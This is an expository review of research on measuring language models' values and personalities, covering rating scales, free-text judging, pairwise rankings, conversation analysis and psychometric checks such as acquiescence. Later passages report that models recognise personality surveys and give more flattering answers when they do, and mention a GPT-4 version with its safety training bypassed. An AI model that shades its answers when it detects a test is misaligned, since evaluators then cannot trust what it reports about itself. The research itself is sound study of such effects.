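Since the model may misuse the scale, one remedy is to let it answer in words and have a separate procedure produce the number. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, argues that a model that rates its own text is like a student marking their own exam. The proposed alternative uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each point *i* on a five-point scale, the researcher writes a typical answer, called an anchor. The program computes how similar the text is to each anchor, stretches the five similarities so that they run from 0 to 1, and turns them into weights:

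*w*<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>/*τ*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*c*<sub>*j*</sub>/*τ*),

where *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the stretched similarity and a smaller *τ* gives more of the weight to the closest anchor. The rating is the weighted mean Σ *i* · *w*<sub>*i*</sub>, rounded to a whole number.

On 69 test answers, this method gave the expected rating 65% to 67% of the time and came within one point 91% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o did better when they rated the answers directly, getting 87% and 83% exactly right. Vera Pichardo therefore recommends the method for its independence rather than its accuracy. In a larger test, the language model's errors varied less than those of the embedding method (a variance of 0.21 against 0.87). Vera Pichardo treats this as a sign of bias, though lower variance is usually an advantage. The errors varied almost as little when GPT-4o rated text written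 by Claude, so the low variance does not come from models rating their own text. A judge from another company may therefore share the original model's tendencies.

Embeddings can miss whether an explanation agrees or disagrees with a claim, because two texts on the same subject get similar lists of numbers even if they express opposite sentiments. Explanations for and against a car ban, for example, share most of their vocabulary. Accuracy in the test ranged from 33% to 90% depending on the subject. A classifier trained on hand-labelled examples looks like a safer choice for explanations of contested claims. Wang and colleagues used one that was right 99% of the time.

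A program should also do any arithmetic. Boustanifar and Mansouri had their models count the specific details in each call and divide by the number of words. The models' word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than double it. Replacing these counts with the true ones raised the average correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47, without any change to how the models had read the text.

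Using a separate procedure to take a rating from the model's explanation can correct a reversed scale or an odd choice of number, but it cannot make the explanation faithful. If the model wrote the explanation to defend a rating it had already given, the new rating will largely repeat the old one. A check on the rating therefore needs text that the model wrote before giving any number, or in a separate run. Even then, a model that gives both sides of every question will get a 5 on every claim. The 5 accurately reflects the text, but it doesn't show whether the model would lean to one side if it had to choose.

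## Whether ratings agree with other ways of finding a model's values

If a model rates the car ban at 6.3 because it leans towards fewer cars, the same leaning should appear when it writes about traffic, advises a resident or picks one of two transport plans. Psychologists call it convergent validity when different methods of measuring one construct give similar results. Ratings and free text mostly agree about which way chat models lean as a group, but they often disagree about single claims. How much this counts against ratings depends on the quality of the other methods, which also have faults.

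### What agreement between methods means

A match between two methods is weak evidence of a model's values if both methods have the same flaw. Two questionnaires can match because both give high scores to a model that agrees with every statement. A model writing an essay doesn't choose from set answers, so a match between its ratings and its essay is better evidence.

Two methods can also agree on one point and disagree on another. Suppose three models rate the car ban at 6, 7 and 8, and a judge places their essays at 8, 7 and 6 on the same scale. Both methods show all three models favouring the ban, but they rank the models in opposite orders.

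A low correlation may only reflect noise. If two methods measure exactly the same thing, with reliabilities *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> and independent errors, the correlation to expect between them is

√(*r*<sub>1</sub> · *r*<sub>2</sub>).

If two methods have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the highest correlation to expect between them is about 0.63, even if they measure the same thing. A researcher who finds a correlation of 0.5 between ratings and essays therefore needs to know how repeatable each method is before concluding that they measure different things.

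### The Political Compass Test with and without a forced choice

Most later critics of ratings cite an experiment by Röttger and colleagues. They first searched for earlier papers that had given language models the Political Compass Test, and found 12 as of February 2024. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. Only three checked the results in any way beyond repeating the same prompts, and one of those only changed the order of the propositions.

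Röttger and colleagues showed ten models the test's 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", with four options from strong disagreement to strong agreement, but did not tell them to choose one. Four of the ten, including both versions of GPT-4, never gave a valid answer, and one version of GPT-3.5 gave only one. Llama 2 13B gave valid answers 45.2% of the time, and an early version of Mistral 7B had the highest rate, 75.8%.

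The researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. But only 6 were refusals to answer, while 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 for one side. So some of the replies the test would discard contained a leaning of sorts, which a reader could have recorded.

The study then used four forced-choice prompts of increasing pressure. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label of an option. The strongest added that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Both GPT-4 versions gave few or no valid answers under any of the prompts, while at least 80.6% of GPT-3.5's answers were valid. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but not the prompts that mentioned dire consequences, and the early Mistral model followed the instructions every time. The same forced-choice prompt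 therefore affects models differently, and a researcher who uses one prompt for all of them may get scores only for the models that follow it.

For the remaining tests, Röttger and colleagues kept the two models that had given the most valid answers, the early Mistral 7B and the newer of two versions of GPT-3.5. They replaced the opening question with ten versions that meant nearly the same thing. When they asked for Mistral's "perspective" on the propositions, it scored −3.6 on the economic axis and −5.2 on the social axis. When they asked how Mistral "perceives" them, it scored −6.0 and −3.5. GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) after a similar change in wording.

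Each of these moves covers about three points on axes 20 points long, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020. The test's makers placed Biden and Trump close together, so this comparison is less dramatic than it sounds. The contradictions on single propositions are easier to interpret. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14.

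### Writing a blog post instead of picking an option

In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues had the same two models write about each proposition in formats such as a blog post, an opinion piece or a podcast. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Its labels matched human labels 99% of the time for Mistral's texts and every time for GPT-3.5's, so classification errors explain very little of the results below.

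On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under most of the multiple-choice prompts and disagreed under most of the writing prompts. Mistral did this on 23. Neither model did the reverse on any proposition.

The changes went in one direction, which suggests that the models respond differently to each format, for example by tending to agree in multiple choice or to object in an essay. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions. In the sample of texts the researchers labelled by hand, 79% disagreed with the proposition.

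This also makes the political results harder to interpret. Röttger and colleagues report that the models generally gave more right-leaning and more libertarian answers in free text. On economic propositions, 66.6% of GPT-3.5's changes and 70.0% of Mistral's went from left to right. But a change from agreement to disagreement counts as a move to the right whenever the proposition is left-wing. If most of the propositions that changed were left-wing, a general tendency to object would look like a shift to the right. Asking the models about each proposition and its opposite would have separated the two explanations.

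The writing prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so this experiment compares two kinds of forced answer. It doesn't show what the models would have written if a user had asked for a blog post and left the stance open. Both models are now very old.

The newer evidence on free text is mixed. Moore and colleagues found larger models only somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple choice, and Rozado's free-text measures placed models on the left, as the tests had. These results support a general claim about which way chat models lean politically, but they do not restore confidence in a rating on a single proposition, where the older models reversed their answer about a third of the time.

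### Advice scored by a model judge

Most users never ask a chatbot what it thinks of a statement, but many ask it what they should do. Ren and colleagues reworded questionnaire items as requests for advice. In one example they give, a model's advice conflicts with its rating of a statement on the same subject. They conclude that ratings have no evident correlation with answers to realistic questions, but one example can't show how common such conflicts are.

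Some of these conflicts may be harmless. One item is "I enjoy having a clear structured mode of life". A model's rating of this item describes the model, while its answer to "Should I structure my life?" describes what it thinks is good for the user. A person who hates routine can sensibly recommend it to a struggling student. The two answers could differ because they concern different things, and a researcher would have to rule this out before calling either one wrong.

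The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, adds its own error. It disagreed with human annotators about the relative scores of the replies in 20% of randomly selected cases.

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, drop the questionnaire items altogether. They start with any text that a model has written. GPT-3.5 Turbo breaks it into short statements that each express a value, such as a belief in equal opportunities. A version of Llama 3 with extra training, called ValueLlama, then decides whether each statement is relevant to a given value. If it is, and the statement takes a side, the statement's score is

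*w* = P(supports the value) − P(opposes the value).

The model's score for that value is the average of *w* over all statements relevant to the value. For example, if one statement has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another has 0.3 and 0.6, *w* is 0.8 for the first and −0.3 for the second, so the model's score is 0.25.

Ye and colleagues compared this method with ratings and with the advice questions from *ValueBench* on 17 models. They looked at pairs of values that should correlate, each from a different theory. The table gives the correlation within each pair when the same method measured both values.

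| Pair of related values | Ratings | Advice questions | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding uncertainty, discomfort with ambiguity | 0.09 | −0.17 | 0.65 |
| Individualism, self-direction | 0.21 | −0.38 | 0.61 |
| Indulgence, hedonism | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.65 |
| Concern for others, benevolence | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.57 |

Another problem with the ratings is that nearly all ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory correlated positively with one another, as they also did in the advice scores. In the theory, some of these values conflict, so someone who cares a lot about power should care less about benevolence. Ye and colleagues attribute the positive correlations to response bias, meaning that some models give high scores to everything.

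Free text does best here, but with only 17 models, a correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.86. Some of the correlation may also come from ValueLlama, which Ye and colleagues acknowledge learned in training which values go together. If it counts every sentence in favour of pleasure as support for both indulgence and hedonism, the two scores will rise and fall together whatever values the tested models have.

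A test on people's writing suggests that free text is not a reliable standard either. Ye and colleagues scored 791 blogs with their method and with an established dictionary that counts words related to each value. For each of four broad values, the correlation between the two scores was between 0.04 and 0.09. Three of the four correlations were below about 0.07, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Ye and colleagues argue that the dictionary misses values that a text only implies, which is plausible. Still, if two methods barely agree on the same blogs, it is unclear which one a model's ratings should match.

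Scores from free text correctly predicted which models were safer 85.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for scores from the advice questions and 56.7% for ratings. But the free text in this test consisted of replies to prompts from the same collection as the safety benchmark, which gave it an advantage over the ratings.

### Realistic replies checked against people's values

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, doubt that judges can recognise values in a text at all. They took samples from two existing collections of texts labelled with values, and asked people how similar each text was to their own thoughts. If a label is right, people who hold that value should find the text more similar. This was true of only 5% of the items from one collection and 10% from the other. The test is strict, because a text can express a value that too many people share for it to separate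 those who hold the value strongly from those who don't.

Their own benchmark uses people's answers instead of labels. They took 104 questions from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five different replies to each. An average of 46 people rated each reply on a six-point scale for how similar it was to their own thoughts, and they also filled in a standard values questionnaire. A reply counts as a measure of a value such as benevolence if people's ratings of it have a correlation of at least 0.3 with their questionnaire scores for that value. The tested model then rates the same replies on the same scale.

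This procedure still relies on ratings but needs no judge, and some of its results are due to chance. Han and colleagues computed 5,200 correlations between replies and values, and 549 met the cutoff of 0.3 or more in either direction. With 46 people, about 4% of correlations would be that strong by chance, so about 220 would have met the cutoff even if none of the replies had measured anything. Testing the items on a second group of people could show which ones are sound.

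The 44 models that Han and colleagues tested mostly gave priority to benevolence, security and self-direction, and scored low on power, achievement and tradition. Ren and colleagues had also found high scores for benevolence, security and self-direction, and low scores for power, in the advice of six older models. The two sets of results overlap, but one would expect this pattern from any polite assistant that doesn't boast, so the overlap does little to show that either method can distinguish one model from another.

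### Asking for both sides of an argument

A rating should match what a model writes only if the model writes roughly the same thing whoever is asking. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests for this consistency with 114,745 pairs of prompts drawn from Wikipedia sections about controversies. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes that they are a necessary part of development. A judge model then scores how far the two replies agree, from −2 for complete disagreement to 2 for complete agreement. A pair scores 2 if the model refuses both prompts and 0 if it refuses only one. The model's consistency score is the average across pairs, rescaled to 0–100.

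| Model | Consistency score | Replies that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.1 | 8.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 42.9 | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 19.5 | 0.1% |
| GLM 4.5 Air without post-training | 7.4 | 0.1% |

Refusals seem to explain little of the gap between Claude and GPT, although Gupta and colleagues say they drive much of the variation between models. In the paper's own figures, when every pair that contains a refusal is left out, Claude Haiku 3.5 still scores about 71 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 69, while GPT-5 stays at about 19. Replies in which the model says it lacks information may matter more. They made up 23.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers, and two such replies can agree without expressing any value.

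The judge's scores span a narrower range than human annotators' scores. On pairs written to be fully consistent, the annotators gave an average of 99 and the judge gave 82. On pairs written to be contradictory, the annotators gave 3 and the judge gave 8. The true differences between models are therefore probably larger than the table shows.

A low score could mean that GPT-5 has no settled view on sweatshops, or that it has one and set it aside because the user asked for an argument, as a debating coach would. Either way, a rating of 3 for "Sweatshops are beneficial" would be a poor guide to what GPT-5 writes when someone asks it to defend sweatshops. A rating is more likely to match what the Claude models write, because they more often hold to one position.

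### Choices and the Bradley-Terry model

Pairwise choices avoid the problem that different models use a scale differently, since the model only has to pick one of two options. To turn many choices into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies chess ratings. It gives each option *A* a strength *θ*<sub>*A*</sub>, and the probability that *A* beats *B* is

P(*A* beats *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ*<sub>*A*</sub> − *θ*<sub>*B*</sub>))).

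Suppose a language model prefers clean air to short journeys three times out of four, and short journeys to free parking three times out of four. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a difference in strength of ln 3, or about 1.1. If free parking has a strength of 0, short journeys have 1.1 and clean air has 2.2. The formula then predicts that the model will prefer clean air to free parking 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), which the researcher can check. If the model usually prefers free parking to clean air, its preferences are circular and no set of strengths will fit them.

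A researcher named Tim, writing on the Alignment Forum, built such rankings for several models. Tim used 43,960 questions written by Zhang and colleagues (2025), each involving two values from a list of 3,302. Anthropic describes Zhang and colleagues' project as a way to see how twelve models handle trade-offs that their developers' written guidelines do not settle. The tested model answers in free text, and another model scores the reply from 0 to 6 on each of the two values. The value with the higher score wins. The ranking formula includes a term that adjusts for questions whose wording favours one of the values.

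To test the rankings, Tim repeatedly fitted them to 90% of the questions and used them to predict the winners in the rest. Guessing would be right half the time. The rankings were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o and 62.4% for o4-mini. So some models seem to have a fairly stable order of priorities, at least as judged by the grader, while for others a general ranking is little help in predicting the next answer. The weaker results may mean that a model's priorities change with the situation, although the Bradley-Terry model assumes they stay fixed. There may also be too little data, since each value appears in only about 27 questions on average.

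The labels can also describe a reply poorly. In one question, a volunteer working with the police asks how investigators recover deleted files in a child abuse case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical details and suggested leaving the matter to the police. The grader gave this reply 2 out of 6 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing", so it counted as a win for legal justice. Caution about giving out forensic methods would describe the reply better, but it was not one of the two values being compared.

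Tim also checked the rankings in longer conversations, using an automated auditor to test four models on 20 pairs of values. Each model favoured the predicted value more often than chance, though Tim had picked pairs where the rankings predicted large differences. When Tim reworded borderline requests to appeal to a model's favourite values, the model generally refused them just as often. A ranking from ordinary questions may therefore not apply where a model follows something more like a fixed rule.

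Mazeika and colleagues had models choose directly between outcomes, without using a grader. They also tested whether a model's choices were coherent enough to fit expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. But as with other forced-choice prompts, the model may have no preference between the options. When Khan and colleagues let GPT-4o answer "No preference", it did so every time, so even a coherent ranking may reflect only how a model breaks ties.

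### Values in real conversations

All the methods so far use questions chosen by researchers. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied real conversations instead. They took 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply called for judgement rather than facts. A Claude model then listed the values each reply expressed, openly or through its advice. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. In a separate check, human reviewers found that the extracted values fitted the conversation 98.8% of the time.

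The result was a list of 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Questionnaires for people hardly cover these values, and Huang and colleagues doubt that a model's score for "valuing hedonism" is useful for understanding the model. For most contested claims, however, these data cannot be used to confirm or refute a rating, because a count of how often Claude is thorough does not show where it stands on abortion.

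Many of the values Claude expressed depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was especially common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Values also depended on the user. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed one of the same values in 20.1% of cases, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted them. Some of the values the method attributes to Claude may therefore be the user's values repeated back. The 3.0% of conversations in which Claude strongly resisted are more informative about its own values, because Claude often stated its ethical reasons in them.

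Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, repeats the exercise with controls for the task, the topic and the user's own values. It covers 309,815 conversations, which took place over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder. They are split evenly across three models and the 20 languages most used with Claude. The researchers grouped the values into 339, looked for those that tend to occur together, and found four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus getting the task done.

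In the conversation data, Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different ideas of how good it is. Ratings also change with the language, so the two methods agree on this general point. Their detailed results can't be checked against each other, because the ratings concerned subjects such as religion and abortion, while the conversation data concern Claude's manner.

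The differences between models are small. On the axis from deference to caution, Claude Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations on the cautious side of the average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 on the deferential side. If conversations' scores are normally distributed, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time. The four axes together account for only 15% of the variation in Claude's values from one conversation to the next.

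Anthropic points out that the axes match people's impressions of the models. Users said that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and the company described Sonnet 4.6 as warm at launch. This is fairly good evidence of convergent validity, since users' impressions don't depend on the labelling. But the comparison is informal, and it would be easy to overlook impressions that didn't match. Claude also did the labelling in both studies, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may be predisposed to find helpfulness because its own training emphasizes being helpful.

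### The case for ratings

Someone who wants to compare fifty models' views on abortion quickly cannot use real conversations, because usually only the company that runs a model has enough of them, and none exist before release. Tim spent about $150 to have an auditor test 20 pairs of values on four models, while a rating takes a few tokens. Ratings are unstable, so each question needs to be repeated with many wordings, and their low cost makes this practical.

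Ratings are also easier to compare with people's views. A pollster can put the same item, with the same options, to a thousand voters. There is no similar sample of voters who have written 62 blog posts or answered hundreds of thousands of requests for advice. Han and colleagues kept a rating scale in their benchmark so that the people and the models could answer the same question.

The strongest argument for ratings is that they need no judge. Free text has to be interpreted before it can be scored, and the quality of that interpretation varies widely. Judging was almost perfect when the judge only had to tell agreement from disagreement, as in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. It was much less reliable when the judge had to score how far a reply leaned or how consistent two replies were. If ratings and judged text conflict, the cause may therefore be an error by the judge.

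Critics can answer that a rating also depends on a judgement, made by the tested model, about how much agreement deserves a 7. Nobody can inspect that step, but anyone can reread an essay and correct the judge. For contested claims, a reasonable compromise is to collect ratings on all of them and free text on a sample, with each claim worded in both directions and people checking some of the judge's decisions. The sample would show whether the model's ratings on that subject at least favour the same side as its writing.

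## Whether a scale made for people measures the same thing in a model

Comparing a model's ratings with people's is useful only if the answers mean the same thing in both cases. Psychologists check this for each new group of people by trying the items on a sample, dropping those that don't work as intended, and testing whether the scores predict anything. What they learn applies to people like those in the sample. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving a questionnaire made for people to a language model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 would not indicate death as it could in a person.

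### Factor analysis and measurement invariance

If a questionnaire measures extraversion, people who agree that they talk a lot should also tend to agree that they make friends easily. Factor analysis looks for groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together across respondents, and explains each group by an unobserved quantity, called a factor. In the simplest version, the answer to item *i* is

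*X*<sub>*i*</sub> = *τ*<sub>*i*</sub> + *λ*<sub>*i*</sub>*ξ* + *ε*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *ξ* is the respondent's level of the trait, *τ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the item's baseline, *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and *ε*<sub>*i*</sub> is everything else. Many personality questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. On a good one, people's answers produce five factors, and each item has a high loading on only one of them. An exploratory analysis lets the data determine the groups, while a confirmatory analysis tests how well the data fit groups that the researcher has fixed in advance.

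A questionnaire has measurement invariance if respondents with the same level of the trait it measures are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. Suppose that people of average conscientiousness rate the item "I check my work for mistakes" at 3 on average (the baseline), and that the expected rating rises by 0.8 for each standard deviation of conscientiousness (the loading). A person's rating of 4.5 then suggests that they are nearly two standard deviations above average. If post-training has taught every chat model to agree with this item, the baseline for models might be 4.5 and the loading close to 0. A model's rating of 4.5 would then be almost no evidence of how it differs from other models.

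### What Cronbach's alpha misses

The usual measure of whether items belong together is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items it is

*α* = *k*/(*k* − 1) · (1 − Σ*σ*<sub>*i*</sub>² / *σ*<sub>*S*</sub>²),

where *σ*<sub>*i*</sub>² is the variance of item *i* across respondents and *σ*<sub>*S*</sub>² is the variance of their total scores. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total is just the sum of the items' variances, and alpha is 0. If the items rise and fall together, the variance of the total is larger and alpha approaches 1. Researchers usually accept 0.7 or more.

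Alpha does not show why the items rise and fall together. Suppose that respondents to a ten-item questionnaire differ only in how readily they say yes. This tendency adds a variance of 1 to each item, and chance adds another 1, so the items' variances sum to 20. If all the items point the same way, the total has a variance of 110, with 100 from the tendency and 10 from chance. Alpha is then 0.91, which looks excellent even though the questionnaire has measured no trait. If five of the items are reverse-keyed, the tendency cancels out of the total, whose variance falls to 10, and alpha is −1.11.

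Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found this pattern in real data. They gave 56 post-trained models 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking. Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items. On instruments where about half the items were reverse-keyed, the average correlation between items was close to zero, and alpha on one task was −0.52. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with internal consistency. In people, this correlation was only −0.41.

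### Saying yes or no to everything

Suppose a model gives a 7 on a scale of 1 to 9 both to "Cities should ban private cars" and to "Cities should allow private cars". Flipping the second rating gives 3, so the average is 5, the same as for a model that answered 5 both times. If acquiescence added 2 points to each rating, 5 is a fair estimate of the model's leaning. But the model may have responded only to the topic and missed which side each claim took, in which case there is no leaning to estimate. A researcher can expose the contradiction by also reporting the average of the two ratings before flipping, minus the midpoint. This is 2 for the model that answered 7 both times and 0 for the one that answered 5.

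A model that gives the same answer to every item can easily score like a person. It scores exactly 3 on any 1-to-5 questionnaire with equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed items, and Sühr and colleagues (2025) mention a sample of people whose average Big Five scores lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on the same scale. An average in the human range is therefore very weak evidence that a model has a personality.

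Early tests suggested that models tend to agree with questionnaire items. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, compared three models with about a million people who had taken a 50-item questionnaire online. To measure this tendency, they subtracted the average flipped score on reverse-keyed items from the average score on the others. On the five-point scale, the difference was close to 0 for people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's figure was within the human range, though higher than 89% of people's.

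In the larger and newer sample tested by Meyer and colleagues, some models tended to agree with items and others to disagree. Five of the 56 gave the same number for all 300 items of a Big Five questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO. To find out what drove the other models' answers, the researchers correlated each respondent's average on ordinary items with their average on reverse-keyed items, before reversing any scores. This correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those who score high on one kind of item score low on the other, and positive if they differ mainly in how readily they agree. It was between −0.69 and −0.82 for 20,993 people, depending on the trait, and between 0.61 and 0.81 for the models. Meyer and colleagues calculate that a general tendency towards one end of the scale accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to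 16% of those between people.

These percentages partly reflect how similar chat models are to one another. If the tendency has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the trait one of 0.2, the tendency accounts for 86% of the variance. If the trait's standard deviation were 0.6, the same tendency would account for 41%. The best models look less biased when the bias is measured by its absolute size. In the ten proprietary models, it was about the same as the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large for openness and extraversion. Among the 46 open-weight models, larger ones were not clearly less biased.

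Meyer and colleagues doubt that the habit of agreeing with users explains the bias, because that habit would push every model towards yes. As an easy remedy, they suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the items instead of rewriting them, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Giving the answer that looks good

Reverse-keyed items do little to address social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. A model can agree that it is reliable and disagree that it is careless, and these answers are consistent but may be flattering. To detect this bias in people, psychologists use statements that few could honestly endorse. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) gives an example from the Marlowe-Crowne scale: "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake".

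To test for social desirability bias, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new session for each batch. When GPT-4 saw 20 items at a time instead of one, its scores on the four traits that people admire rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points on a five-point scale, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change was 1.20 times the standard deviation among people. With ten items at a time, the change was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

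The models probably changed their answers because they recognised the test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey from five of its items more than 90% of the time. GPT-4 also changed its answer to a single item when told that the item came from such a survey, so the effect does not depend on the model seeing its earlier answers. Reversing the wording of every item roughly halved the shift, to 0.54 standard deviations, so acquiescence may explain some of the effect but not all of it.

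Salecha and colleagues call the shift a bias, which assumes that the answers to single items are closer to the truth. Those answers were all near the midpoint, between 2.87 and 3.64, so they could equally be noncommittal replies from a model with too little context. In that case, the answers to the batch would better reflect the character that post-training gave the model. Only a comparison with the model's behaviour could show which explanation is right.

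There is some evidence that post-training contributes to the flattering answers. Bodroža and colleagues, who also found mostly socially desirable profiles in the seven models they tested, describe an experiment by Jen-tse Huang and colleagues (2024) with a version of GPT-4 whose safety training had been bypassed. Its answers were less socially desirable and closer to people's, but it scored higher on psychopathy than the people and the other models.

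It is unknown how far this bias applies to contested claims. Salecha and colleagues suspect that it is weaker on subjects where no answer is clearly more admirable, or that appear less often in training data. A researcher could test this by asking a model to rate contested claims one at a time and then twenty at a time.

### Evidence that some models pass

The most extensive favourable evidence comes from Serapio-García and colleagues. They combined 50 short biographies with five versions of the instructions and five versions of the answer scale to simulate 1,250 respondents for each model. Each respondent rated 419 items, including all 300 from the IPIP-NEO and 44 from a second Big Five questionnaire. The rest came from 11 tests of related characteristics, such as aggression and creativity.

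The table shows how strongly scores for the same trait correlated between the two questionnaires, and how much stronger those correlations were than the ones between different traits.

| Model | Same trait | Excess over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.28 | 0.09 |
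| Llama 2 70B without post-training | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Serapio-García and colleagues required an excess of at least 0.40. Five of the 18 models reached it, but none of the six without post-training did. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for different traits still correlated at about 0.56 in absolute value (second column), so the questionnaires may mostly have measured something common to all the traits, such as how pleasant each character was.

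Alpha was in the mid to high 0.90s for Flan-PaLM 62B, but between −0.55 and 0.67 for PaLM 62B, which had no instruction training. Acquiescence can't easily explain the high figures, because the IPIP-NEO has nearly equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed items. The better models also reproduced known links between traits and other characteristics. For example, the conscientious characters that Flan-PaLM 540B played also tended to value achievement (a correlation of 0.74). But the study covers whether the items form the right factors only in an exploratory appendix.

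*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' values have the same structure as people's, using Schwartz's theory of values. The theory arranges 19 values in a circle. Neighbours, such as self-direction and stimulation, tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. Rozen and colleagues gave six models a 57-item questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts, at two temperatures. They used the correlations between values to draw a map for each model, then measured its distance from the map for 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, with 0 being a perfect match.

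With the plain questionnaire, the distance was between 0.42 and 0.92. GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, where people rank it 16th, and caring for close others 18th, where people rank it first. The best prompt, called a value anchor, told the model to answer as a person who holds one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". It reduced the distance to between 0.10 and 0.23. Prompts that gave the model an invented name or demographic profile usually helped less, though some of them did about as well for the two Gemma models.

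The anchor mentions only one value, so the model has to infer how to rate the others. In five of the six models, ratings fell smoothly with distance from the anchored value around the circle. These models have clearly learned which values people tend to combine. But the researchers created the differences between respondents by anchoring the model to each value in turn, so this result too concerns how well a model plays an assigned role. The failure of the plain prompt is only weak evidence that the model has no coherent values of its own, because the answers hardly varied between runs, and correlations can't be detected without variation.

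### Evidence that the structure breaks down

The 2023 study by Sühr and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as 100 different characters. People's answers to it form five clear blocks of items, but none of the models' answers did. Only GPT-4's answers separated ordinary items from reverse-keyed ones, and only to a limited degree.

A confirmatory analysis gave more mixed results. One common index of fit has a maximum of 1, and 0.95 is the usual standard. When the researchers assumed a single factor for each trait, the index was 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.79 for people, both below the standard. When they divided each trait into three narrower parts, as the test's designers intended, it rose to 0.90 for people and fell to 0.55 for GPT-4. Judged by alpha alone, Llama 2 would have seemed a better respondent than people, with 0.94 against their 0.87,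 but its fit with one factor per trait was only 0.49.

In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave three GPT models the 60-item HEXACO and a questionnaire on dark traits such as sadistic cruelty, without assigning characters. They ran both questionnaires about 400 times on each model, varying the temperature, and compared the results with those of 365 people in the UK. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out factor analysis. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first HEXACO factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits, as one would expect if the answers depended more on an item's direction than on its content.

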